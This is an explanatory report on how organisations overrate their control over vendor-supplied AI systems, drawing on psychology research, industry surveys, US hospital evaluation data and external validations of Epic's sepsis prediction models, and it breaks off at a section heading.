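# Perceived and actual control over deployed AI systems, and why organisations over-trust vendor assurances

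## What control over a purchased AI system consists of

An organisation controls an artificial intelligence (AI) system it uses if it can know what the system is doing and can correct or stop it. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies often buy such systems instead of building them. The vendor, the company that builds or hosts the system and sells its use, knows most about how it works and can change it. But the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, is responsible to patients, customers or claimants for the results.

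Much of what a deployer knows about its system comes from vendor assurances. A vendor assurance is any statement or document from a vendor that leads a deployer to believe a system is accurate, safe, fair or compliant, such as a sales presentation, a certificate or a contract clause. Many assurances are true, but a false one can make a deployer feel about as much in control as a true one.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 2,000 claims a day. Fifty caseworkers used to read them all, forty claims each. The office then bought a tool that scores every claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to pay someone money they are not entitled to. Claims above a certain score go to a caseworker, and the rest go straight to payment. Seven caseworkers now check claims, and the other forty-three have moved to other work.

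The tool has several layers, although the office thinks of it as one thing. A model, which is a large set of numbers fitted to past examples, turns the contents of a claim into a score. The vendor writes instructions that go to the model with every claim and tell it what to look for. Separate programs called filters remove some inputs before they reach the model and hold back some of its outputs. The tool also draws on connected data, such as the office's payment history or a table of current benefit rates. Its settings include the score above which a claim goes to a caseworker. Nearly all of this runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may rent the model from another company. A change in any layer can change which claims reach a caseworker, but the office can see and alter perhaps two of the layers.

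### Four abilities

Actual control is the deployer's demonstrated ability to do four things:

1. say which system is running;
2. know its error rate on the deployer's own cases;
3. notice when it fails;
4. correct it or stop it in time.

Perceived control is what the deployer believes about the same four abilities. The belief may be correct, or even too modest if a careful deployer has better evidence than it realises. Actual control differs from perceived control in that it has been demonstrated, which means somebody has tried to use the abilities and recorded what happened.

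*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the people responsible can pick it out and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. The first three abilities on the list above belong to monitoring and the last to intervention. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can produce an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

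Vendors can change an AI system without renaming it or notifying the customer. The benefits office believes it knows which system is running, but it is relying on the product name on the invoice and login page, which would stay the same after such a change. To prove that it knows, the office would have to show, for a claim the tool scored on 3 March, which version of the model produced the score and which instructions, table of benefit rates and threshold were used. An office that cannot show this also cannot tell whether an error rate it measured in January still applies, because the system may have changed since then.

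### Accuracy in counts

The office probably bases its belief about errors on a figure from the vendor, such as "90 per cent accurate". It can conclude little from that figure. Suppose that 100 of the day's 2,000 claims are actually wrong, and that the tool sorts them as follows.

| | Tool flags the claim | Tool passes the claim | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound claims | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
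| All claims | 280 | 1,720 | 2,000 |

The tool correctly classifies 90 wrong claims and 1,710 sound ones, or 1,800 out of 2,000, so the vendor's figure of 90 per cent is true. But a tool that never flagged anything would be right about all 1,900 sound claims and score 95 per cent, despite being useless. Overall accuracy combines success at flagging wrong claims with success at passing sound ones, and when wrong claims are rare, it mostly reflects the second, easier task.

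Separate measures avoid this. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 90 of the 100 wrong claims, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 1,710 of the 1,900 sound claims, also 90 per cent. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are true cases, here 100 of 2,000, or 5 per cent.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. For the seven caseworkers, it is 90 out of 280, or about 32 per cent. About two in three alerts are false alarms, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. The share of correct alerts falls further when wrong claims are rarer, even if the tool stays the same. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the day brings 20 wrong claims, of which the tool catches 18, and 1,980 sound ones, of which it flags 198. Only 18 of the 216 alerts, or one in twelve,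 are then correct.

A vendor may instead quote an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen wrong claim higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The office's day contains 100 wrong claims and 1,900 sound ones, which make 190,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the wrong claim has the higher score in 180,500 of them. The AUROC is a fair summary of how well the tool ranks claims, but it contains no information about the threshold, which determines how many claims reach a caseworker and how many wrong ones are missed. If an update halved every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but an office that kept flagging everything above 60 would flag nothing.

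The office can prove the second ability by filling in a table like the one above with its own claims. The left-hand column is fairly easy, since caseworkers establish the truth about flagged claims as part of their job. The right-hand column is harder because nobody reads the 1,720 claims that the tool passes. The 10 wrong ones among them go unnoticed, and without them the office cannot work out the sensitivity. It has to check a sample of passed claims by hand. Even if it checked a hundred a day, it would find no wrong claims on more than half of all days. Over twenty working days it would find about twelve, which is enough for a rough estimate.

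### Noticing and stopping

The office believes that it would notice a failure because seven experienced people work with the tool all day. If the tool got worse and caught only 60 of the 100 wrong claims instead of 90, the number of alerts would fall from 280 to 250, which looks like a quiet day. The number of wrong claims going straight to payment would rise from 10 to 40. The only sign of the failure in the caseworkers' own work would be a rise in the share of false alarms from 68 to 76 per cent. That change would be hard to notice even for people reading every alert with full attention, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself, can reduce that attention.

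The monthly sample of passed claims would show the change, with wrong claims rising from twelve to about forty-six. An office that had run such a sample and detected a failure that way would have evidence that it notices failures. Without a real failure to cite, it could mix old claims with known faults into the day's intake and measure how long anyone takes to notice a drop in the number caught.

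The office can stop the tool, because its contract lets it suspend the service and the administrator's page has an off switch. But 2,000 claims will still arrive the next morning, and seven caseworkers can read only 280 of them. The other 1,720 must either wait or go to payment unread. If they wait, the backlog after a five-day week is 8,600 claims, most of them from people who have a sound case and need the money. Being able to switch the tool off therefore doesn't show that the office can manage without it. The only convincing proof is a rehearsal in which the office switches the tool off on an ordinary working day, brings staff back from their other duties, and times how long it takes before claims move again.

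Smaller interventions are often better. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital uses a tool to read head scans, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it gets wrong and reports the fault to the vendor. The benefits office might similarly send all housing claims to caseworkers and leave the rest to the tool. The office can also lower the threshold itself, which catches more wrong claims but also causes more false alarms. Retraining the model is up to the vendor. How quickly the office needs to act depends on the harm. It can usually recover an overpayment, with some trouble, but a family that loses its home because of a delayed claim does not get the home back when the payment arrives.

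### Where the word "perceived" comes from

The suspicion that people overrate their control is based on two findings in psychology. The findings concern different beliefs, and one has held up much better than the other.

The older of the two ideas is the illusion of control. The psychologist Ellen Langer, in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She proposed that people become overconfident when games of pure chance include features of skilled activity, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) recounts her best-known experiment, in which office workers bought a one-dollar lottery ticket; 27 picked their own and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. Just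 before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others for $1.96. In another of her studies, some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a lottery with visibly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over successive days, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, against 32 per cent of the others.

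These results have not replicated well. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, who tried in four experiments to reproduce the findings of Langer and a later team and failed each time. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran the largest test, with 17 preregistered experiments and 10,825 participants. In one, people who chose their own lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people given random numbers. Klusowski and colleagues point out that a high asking price need not reflect a belief about the odds. Langer's choosers may have asked for more because they liked the football player pictured on their ticket, or because they feared they would regret selling a winning ticket. In a few later experiments, choosers did rate their option as more likely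 to win, but they had believed this before choosing, and the belief produced the choice.

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they wonder whether this version of Langer's claim is a straw man, since she treated choice as one factor among several. They also describe people responding to controls that don't affect the outcome. Some slot machines have a "stopper" button for braking the reels. The machine has fixed the outcome by the time the reels spin, but many gamblers still feel that they caused the win. In a study of patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, those who had a dial that supposedly lowered the level panicked less, even though the dial did nothing.

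The lottery is an imperfect comparison for a deployer, because an AI system is not a game of chance and the office has some real influence over it. The stopper button is a closer comparison, since the worry is about a switch that feels effective but that nobody has tested. If Klusowski and colleagues are right, an office's overconfidence in a tool it chose may well predate the contract.

The second finding, the illusion of explanatory depth, has stronger evidence. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the item works,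 answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the result. Later researchers have found the same pattern in children, in experts and in people's understanding of public policies.

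Part of the reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Students who saw each device whole gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7, while those who saw its parts exposed gave 4.22. The gap appeared for every device except a spray bottle. Staff at a benefits office see their tool whole. They know the login page, the colour of the alerts and the monthly report, and could easily mistake that familiarity for knowledge of the layers underneath. Being able to look things up may add to the effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. Access to a vendor's helpdesk might have the same effect,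 though that is a guess.

The office does not need to understand how the model works to have any of the four abilities. It can measure a system's error rate, for example, without being able to explain the system. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) argues that shallow understanding is normal for scientists as well as everyone else. Most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signal becomes a picture, and they rely, with good reason, on colleagues who know. Science works because scientists have learned whom to trust and about what. The office likewise needs a reason for its trust that does not depend on how well it feels it understands the product.

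Both lines of research studied individuals, mostly students, online volunteers and people buying lottery tickets. Applying the results to organisations is an inference, and organisations could be more or less overconfident than individuals. Different people in an organisation know and believe different things about a system. The purchasing manager has read the brochure, the caseworkers know how many alerts are false, and the director assures the minister that the tool is under control. Written procedures and review by a colleague might correct any one person's overconfidence. They might also preserve it, because when each person knows only a part, nobody has to write out the whole explanation, which is the step that lowered the ratings in the laboratory.

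## How much control organisations report and how much they can show

Surveys provide more direct evidence about organisations than the laboratory findings do, because the respondents run, audit or pay for AI systems at work. Most of these surveys record only how much control respondents believe they have. A few also include a question about what the organisation has done, and comparing the two answers gives a rough measure of how far belief exceeds evidence.

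### Stopping a system

In early 2026 ISACA, an international association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, asked people in the profession how fast their employer could stop an AI system if a security incident occurred. *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of the 681 respondents in Europe did not know, and 21 per cent said within half an hour. Of the more than 3,400 respondents worldwide, 56 per cent did not know, 32 per cent believed they could halt a system within an hour, and 7 per cent expected to need longer (ISACA, 2026).

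The claim in the European title goes further than the data. A privacy officer may not know a figure that the operations team has on file, so a "don't know" answer does not always mean that the organisation lacks the figure. ISACA also suggests that in most organisations a faulty system could run for more than half an hour, but the 59 per cent who answered "don't know" gave no time. These respondents were not overconfident either, since they admitted that they did not know.

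Another question in the same poll allows a partial check on the 32 per cent who believed they could stop an AI system within an hour. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12 per cent of respondents said that their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. Even if all of that 12 per cent were among the 32, at least a fifth of all respondents believed they could stop a system within an hour without having a regularly tested procedure. Some of them may be right, because certain tools have a simple off switch, but without a drill they are relying on an estimate. A further 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

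ISACA also asked whether organisations could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. It announced that 43 per cent of global respondents had "high confidence", but this figure combines those who were "completely" and "fairly" confident, according to an accompanying article (ISACA, 2026). In Europe, the combined figure was 42 per cent, and only 11 per cent were completely confident.

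### Seeing which systems are in use

People report more confidence about visibility, meaning knowledge of which AI is in use and where. AuditBoard's *From blueprint to reality* presents a survey of more than 400 governance and audit professionals in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Panterra Group, a research firm, ran the survey for AuditBoard, which sells software for managing risk and audits. AuditBoard reports that 92 per cent of respondents were confident in their visibility into third-party AI use, but only two-thirds of organisations conducted formal, AI-specific risk assessments of third-party models. On those figures, at least a quarter of respondents were confident even though their organisations did not conduct such assessments.

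AuditBoard calls this overconfidence, but the two answers are about different things. A company could keep a complete list of the AI in its suppliers' products and never assess the risk of any of it. AuditBoard also words the comparison differently in different accounts. Its *New report on AI governance a call to action for internal auditors* contrasts the 90 per cent of organisations that say they have visibility into their use of AI generally, including unapproved tools, with the 67 per cent that conduct formal risk assessments.

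In late 2025, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 300 senior security, technology and risk leaders in North America and Europe for CultureAI, which sells tools for controlling employees' use of AI. Simonnet's *The State of Enterprise AI Usage* reports that 72 per cent believed they had full visibility into AI usage, yet 65 per cent uncovered unauthorised AI. If both figures refer to all 300 people, at least 37 per cent gave both answers.

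Repeated surprises are hard to reconcile with full visibility, so some of these leaders probably overstated how much they could see. But an organisation that never looks for unauthorised tools will find none, and its managers may feel just as confident. The 65 per cent may therefore include some of the more careful organisations in the sample.

The security company Heimdal surveyed 500 IT professionals in the United Kingdom and 500 in the United States through the online platform Pollfish in May 2026 (Heimdal, 2026). Among British teams with full visibility into AI use, 56 per cent named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27 per cent of teams with no visibility. Teams may worry more because they see more, or they may look harder because they are worried. In either case, a lack of concern is poor evidence of control.

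### Executives, practitioners and managers

Heimdal's main finding is that executives are more likely than mid-level practitioners to say that their organisation has AI risk under control. In the United States, 29 per cent of executives said so, against 7 per cent of the practitioners who manage that risk. The British figures were 18 and 11 per cent. Heimdal describes this as a divide inside the same organisations, but the survey sampled individuals, and nothing in the published method indicates that Heimdal matched executives with their own staff. Some of the difference could therefore come from the companies they work for. Even among the American executives, 71 per cent did not say that the risk was under control.

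The largest of the recent surveys went to 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran it across North America, Asia Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, does not name a sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. Avanade may have paid for the survey, since it had previously commissioned Vanson Bourne for research described in its *Mid-market organizations bullish about AI, expecting up to 4X returns*.

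In each of five categories of AI, more than half of the respondents said that their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. Eighty-seven per cent said that their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control the use of AI. The same percentage wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, so some respondents may have taken "a better way to approve" to mean a quicker one, rather than admitting that their control was weak.

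Of the companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, a quarter reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions (the rights that let an AI system act in other software). This is better evidence than a general wish for improvement, because the respondents were describing something that had happened. However, Pogorelec gives no comparable figure for companies that moved slowly, so the result can't show that speed was the cause.

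### What these surveys can support

ISACA, AuditBoard, Heimdal and CultureAI all sell things that an organisation worried about its AI might buy. ISACA, for example, sells courses and three new AI credentials. A sponsor can get a helpful headline without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and which two percentages to print side by side. Respondents describe their own employers from memory, and nobody checks their answers. Many of the questions about visibility also concern staff who use public chatbots without permission, which is a different problem from controlling a system that the organisation has bought.

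Many people whose work includes overseeing technology do not know how fast their organisation could stop an AI system, and they have no obvious reason to pretend ignorance. At least a fifth of ISACA's respondents believed their organisation could stop a system within a particular time, but had no regularly tested procedure to support that belief. Confidence was common about visibility, but doubt was more common than confidence about stopping a system and about overall risk. The surveys therefore do not establish that most organisations wrongly believe they are in control.

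### US hospitals

The American Hospital Association's annual IT survey is much stronger evidence. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks for it to be completed by the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT. A total of 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals replied in 2024, a response rate of 51 per cent. The federal government funds the survey, and analysts weight the answers to better represent hospitals nationally.

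The questions are also better for this purpose because they concern what hospitals have evaluated rather than how confident they feel. The association asks what share of their predictive models hospitals have evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", with separate answers for accuracy, bias, and evaluation or monitoring after the model goes into use. A typical predictive model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. Evaluation on a hospital's own data comes close to local validation, which means testing a system on the deployer's own cases, with outcomes the deployer has established.

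ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published the results in September 2025. The percentages below refer to hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Evaluation, by year | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63 | 17 | 80 | – |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71 | 11 | 82 | 15 |
| Bias, 2023 | 44 | 29 | 73 | – |
| Bias, 2024 | 57 | 17 | 74 | 21 |
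| Monitoring after launch, 2024 | 58 | 20 | 79 | 18 |

(The monitoring figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Published figures for how many hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy in 2023 differ widely, although they come from the same survey. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 61 per cent of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. McDill (2025) repeats these figures in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. ONC's figure for accuracy is 80 per cent. The difference is almost certainly in the threshold, because ONC includes every hospital that evaluated at least a few models. If only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models count, ONC's figures are 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, close to Nong's. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine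 Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed the data separately and found 62.6 per cent for accuracy with the stricter threshold.

The stricter count is more informative for patients. A hospital that has tested two of its ten models is included in the 80 per cent, but a patient there would most likely encounter an untested model. The stricter count also shows more of the improvement between 2023 and 2024, when the share of hospitals doing any evaluation hardly changed but the share evaluating all or most models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias.

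Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used an even stricter measure, counting how many of the three kinds of check each hospital had applied to most or all of its models. In 2024, 46.7 per cent had applied all three this widely and 32.6 per cent had applied none. A hospital that had checked only a few of its models would be counted in the 32.6 per cent.

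When asked about accuracy, 82 per cent of hospitals reported some evaluation, 15 per cent did not know, and about 3 per cent said they had evaluated nothing. Yet only 3 per cent chose "none of the above" when asked who was accountable for evaluation, and 74 per cent named more than one person or group. So a fair number of hospitals have assigned the job, but the person answering for their IT cannot say whether anyone has done it. A department that the respondent seldom hears from may have done the work. Even so, a hospital is poorly placed to demonstrate a model's error rate if its best-informed respondent cannot say whether the model was tested.

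Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unable to say who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. Such a large rise in one year may partly reflect how people filled in the form, but it bears directly on the first of the four abilities, saying which system is running.

### Which hospitals check least

Independent hospitals check their predictive AI the least. In 2024, 41 per cent of those using it had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 31 per cent had done so for bias, while 38 per cent had monitored them after launch. The figures for members of multi-hospital systems were 76, 62 and 62 per cent. The gap in accuracy evaluation widened from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Government-owned hospitals and critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, also lagged, at 53 and 59 per cent for accuracy.

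Expertise is a likely reason. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found local evaluation was more common at hospitals that built their own models. Building a model takes many of the same skills as evaluating one. Only 23 per cent of independent hospitals using predictive AI had built any models, compared with 55 per cent of system members, while 82 per cent used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. The hospitals with the least evidence of their own therefore often depend most on the vendor's evidence.

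Organisations that buy models from a vendor can still test them. Among customers of Epic, the market leader, 80 per cent had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 per cent of other vendors' customers. Epic's customers may have more staff and money, and the effect of those resources cannot be separated from that of any help Epic gives them using the survey data.

Hospital leaders also report difficulty verifying vendors' claims, although the evidence is thin. Black Book Research surveyed 182 of them in late 2025, and 80 per cent said the claims were hard to verify without formal governance, according to Advisory Board (2025). In Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), 22 per cent were highly confident that they could give regulators or payers a complete, auditable explanation within 30 days.

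### How far to trust the hospital figures

The hospital survey still relies on self-reporting. The association doesn't ask for test results, and a quick look at fifty charts counts the same as a year-long study. A hospital that tested a model, found that it performed poorly and kept using it would also count as having evaluated it. Because the question covers "your hospital or health system", a small hospital can answer yes if a larger one in the same group tested the model, though their patients may be quite different.

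Some answers may not be independent of each other either. For-profit hospitals reported identical rates of testing for accuracy and for bias, at 83 per cent in 2024 and 85 per cent in 2023, whereas every other ownership group reported much less testing for bias than for accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a few large chains gave one set of answers for all their hospitals.

Most of these weaknesses would make the figures too high. So would non-response, since Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and independent. Weighting corrects for such differences only as far as the analysts can measure them. The 71 per cent figure is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate. About three in ten hospitals using predictive AI did not report checking most of their models for accuracy, and about four in ten did not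 report monitoring most of them after launch.

These figures describe predictive models, and hospitals have since taken up generative AI, which produces text such as consultation notes. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5 per cent of hospitals had integrated it with their health records in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the figure was 61 per cent a year later. Among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that had done all three checks on most or all of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that had done one. Everson and colleagues think the hospitals that tested more may have been waiting for better evidence.

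The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes separate questions on evaluating generative AI. It also covers the share of a hospital's AI tools for which the hospital has information on development, testing and intended use. A hospital needs this information to judge a vendor's claims. The association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) keeps these questions and adds agentic AI, which completes tasks on its own, to the list of tools a hospital may be using.

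## What a vendor's accuracy figure says about the buyer's own cases

A hospital that has not tested a model itself has little to go on except the vendor's accuracy figure, which comes from a test on a particular set of cases. The vendor chose those cases, decided what counted as a true case, left out cases the system couldn't score, set a threshold for alerts and picked a metric. Even if the vendor reports the figure honestly, it can be wrong for a buyer whose cases or choices differ.

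The best-documented example is software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment can save lives, so hospitals want a warning. Epic, the health-records company, has released two versions of a sepsis model. Both give every patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

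### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its documentation for customers, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, a score of 6, the model flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6 per cent of the stays, or about 2,500, so the model missed it in roughly 1,700.

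Epic's model also fell short of the company's figures at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the Michigan result with two later studies, covering eleven hospital samples and 922,754 patients in total. The pooled AUROC was 0.65. The best sample reached 0.72, which is below the bottom of Epic's range, and the worst reached 0.54, barely better than chance.

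Nine of the eleven samples came from hospitals in a single network, including the samples with the best and worst results. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROC had the most sepsis, at about 12 per cent of patients, compared with between 4 and 5 per cent at the two with the highest AUROC. This may be because a hospital with a lot of sepsis also has many other very ill patients, whose test results resemble those of patients with sepsis.

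Version 1 did better in a more recent comparison. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran it in the background at four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, so it matched Epic's claim in at least one of them. Their study included everyone seen in the emergency department, whereas the samples in the meta-analysis were admitted patients. This probably explains part of the difference, because many emergency patients go home within hours and plainly do not have sepsis, so a model can easily rank them below someone who does.

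The definition of a true case also differed. Researchers now mostly use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection together with a marked decline in organ function. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic classified cases by lactic acid values, rather than Sepsis-3, when it developed version 1. A model that is good at predicting cases under one definition may be mediocre under the other, and doctors in a hospital that uses Sepsis-3 will judge the alerts by that definition.

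Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, so the model appears to have predicted something the doctor already knew. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons Epic's results differed from the hospitals'.

The timing of alerts matters just as much. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023, and version 1 raised an alert in 7,183 of them. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within six hours, the window Epic recommends, 550 alerts (7.6 per cent) were correct. If it counts as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, 2,253 (31.4 per cent) were correct, but about half of these came after sepsis had begun. A vendor could truthfully quote either percentage, although the higher one includes warnings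 that came too late.

### Epic's other predictive tools

Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's figures for other tools with the results of outside studies. Some of Epic's claims held up well.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Deterioration on a ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
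| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The one hospital that checked Epic's accuracy figure for deaths in intensive care found it reliable. For deterioration, the average across samples was almost exactly what Epic had reported, but individual samples ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The lowest result came from 500 patients with COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when Epic released its first models. A hospital therefore cannot be sure of its own result even when the vendor's claim is accurate on average.

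The end-of-life tool's shortfall is partly due to whom the researchers tested. In a study of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, its AUROC was 0.82. The other two studies included only cancer patients and found 0.73 and 0.71. Among older people in general, much of a model's AUROC comes from ranking the gravely ill above the healthy, which is fairly easy. Nearly everyone with advanced cancer is gravely ill, so few of those easy comparisons remain. A cancer centre should therefore expect the lower figures, even if the vendor measured its higher one carefully. But 0.82 is still well below Epic's 0.89, so the patient mix does not explain the whole gap.

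For the tools where Epic disclosed the number of test sites, it had tested each at no more than three. Outside studies can also be biased, since researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. Patel and colleagues think this could have made their averages too high.

### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients before switching it on. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with two people from Epic in February 2025 as their source for these numbers.

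They then measured version 2 themselves, in live use, on 227,091 hospital visits at the same four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each so that the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate of sepsis, after exclusions (%) | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
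| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity (%) | 83 | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

Epic's claim broadly held. The AUROC was 0.01 below Epic's range at Michigan and above it at two other systems. Version 2 was also more accurate than version 1 at all four systems. It kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an AUROC still between 0.80 and 0.90. Buyers who relied on Epic's claims were better served with version 2 than with version 1.

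Even a correct AUROC gives a hospital little idea of how many false alarms its nurses will see. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients version 2 flagged did not have sepsis.

### Why most alerts are wrong

The share of correct alerts, or positive predictive value, follows from three numbers by Bayes' rule, a theorem for working out how probable something is in the light of evidence. A patient can trigger an alert in two ways. The patient may have sepsis and the model catches it, which happens with a probability equal to the base rate times the sensitivity. Or the patient doesn't have sepsis and the model raises a false alarm, with a probability of (1 − base rate) times (1 − specificity). The positive predictive value is the share of all alerts that arise in the first way:

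positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

For Michigan the base rate is 0.041, the sensitivity 0.60 and the specificity 0.83:

(0.041 × 0.60) ÷ [(0.041 × 0.60) + (0.959 × 0.17)] = 0.0246 ÷ (0.0246 + 0.1630) ≈ 0.13

Out of every 10,000 patients, 410 have sepsis, and the model catches 246 of them. It also flags 1,630 of the 9,590 who do not have it. As at the benefits office, false alarms far outnumber true alerts because true cases are rare. For half of Michigan's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 83 to about 97.4 per cent.

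The base rate also explains why a larger share of alerts were correct in Oregon than at MetroHealth, even though MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four in the table and Oregon had one of the worst. Sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon, so a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced a larger share of correct alerts there. If MetroHealth had had Michigan's specificity with its own base rate of 1.8 per cent, only about 6 per cent of its alerts would have been correct.

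A buyer can do this calculation before signing. It needs the sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, which it can demand from the vendor, and its own base rate, which it should know better than the vendor does. The accuracy of the result depends on whether sensitivity and specificity carry over to the buyer's own cases, and the table shows specificity falling from 96 to 83 per cent between one health system and another. But even a rough forecast of 13 per cent, or 6, would help a hospital prepare for the workload.

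### A threshold that does not travel

To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory could set it at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases than Emory does. Using Michigan's setting at Emory would have given staff more false alarms. A score of 30 therefore means different things in different hospitals, even when they use the same product.

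Epic suggested a threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2 of its sepsis model, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Epic leaves the final choice to each health system. That is sensible, but a hospital can choose well only if it has measured how each threshold affects its own patients.

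### Patients who drop out of the count

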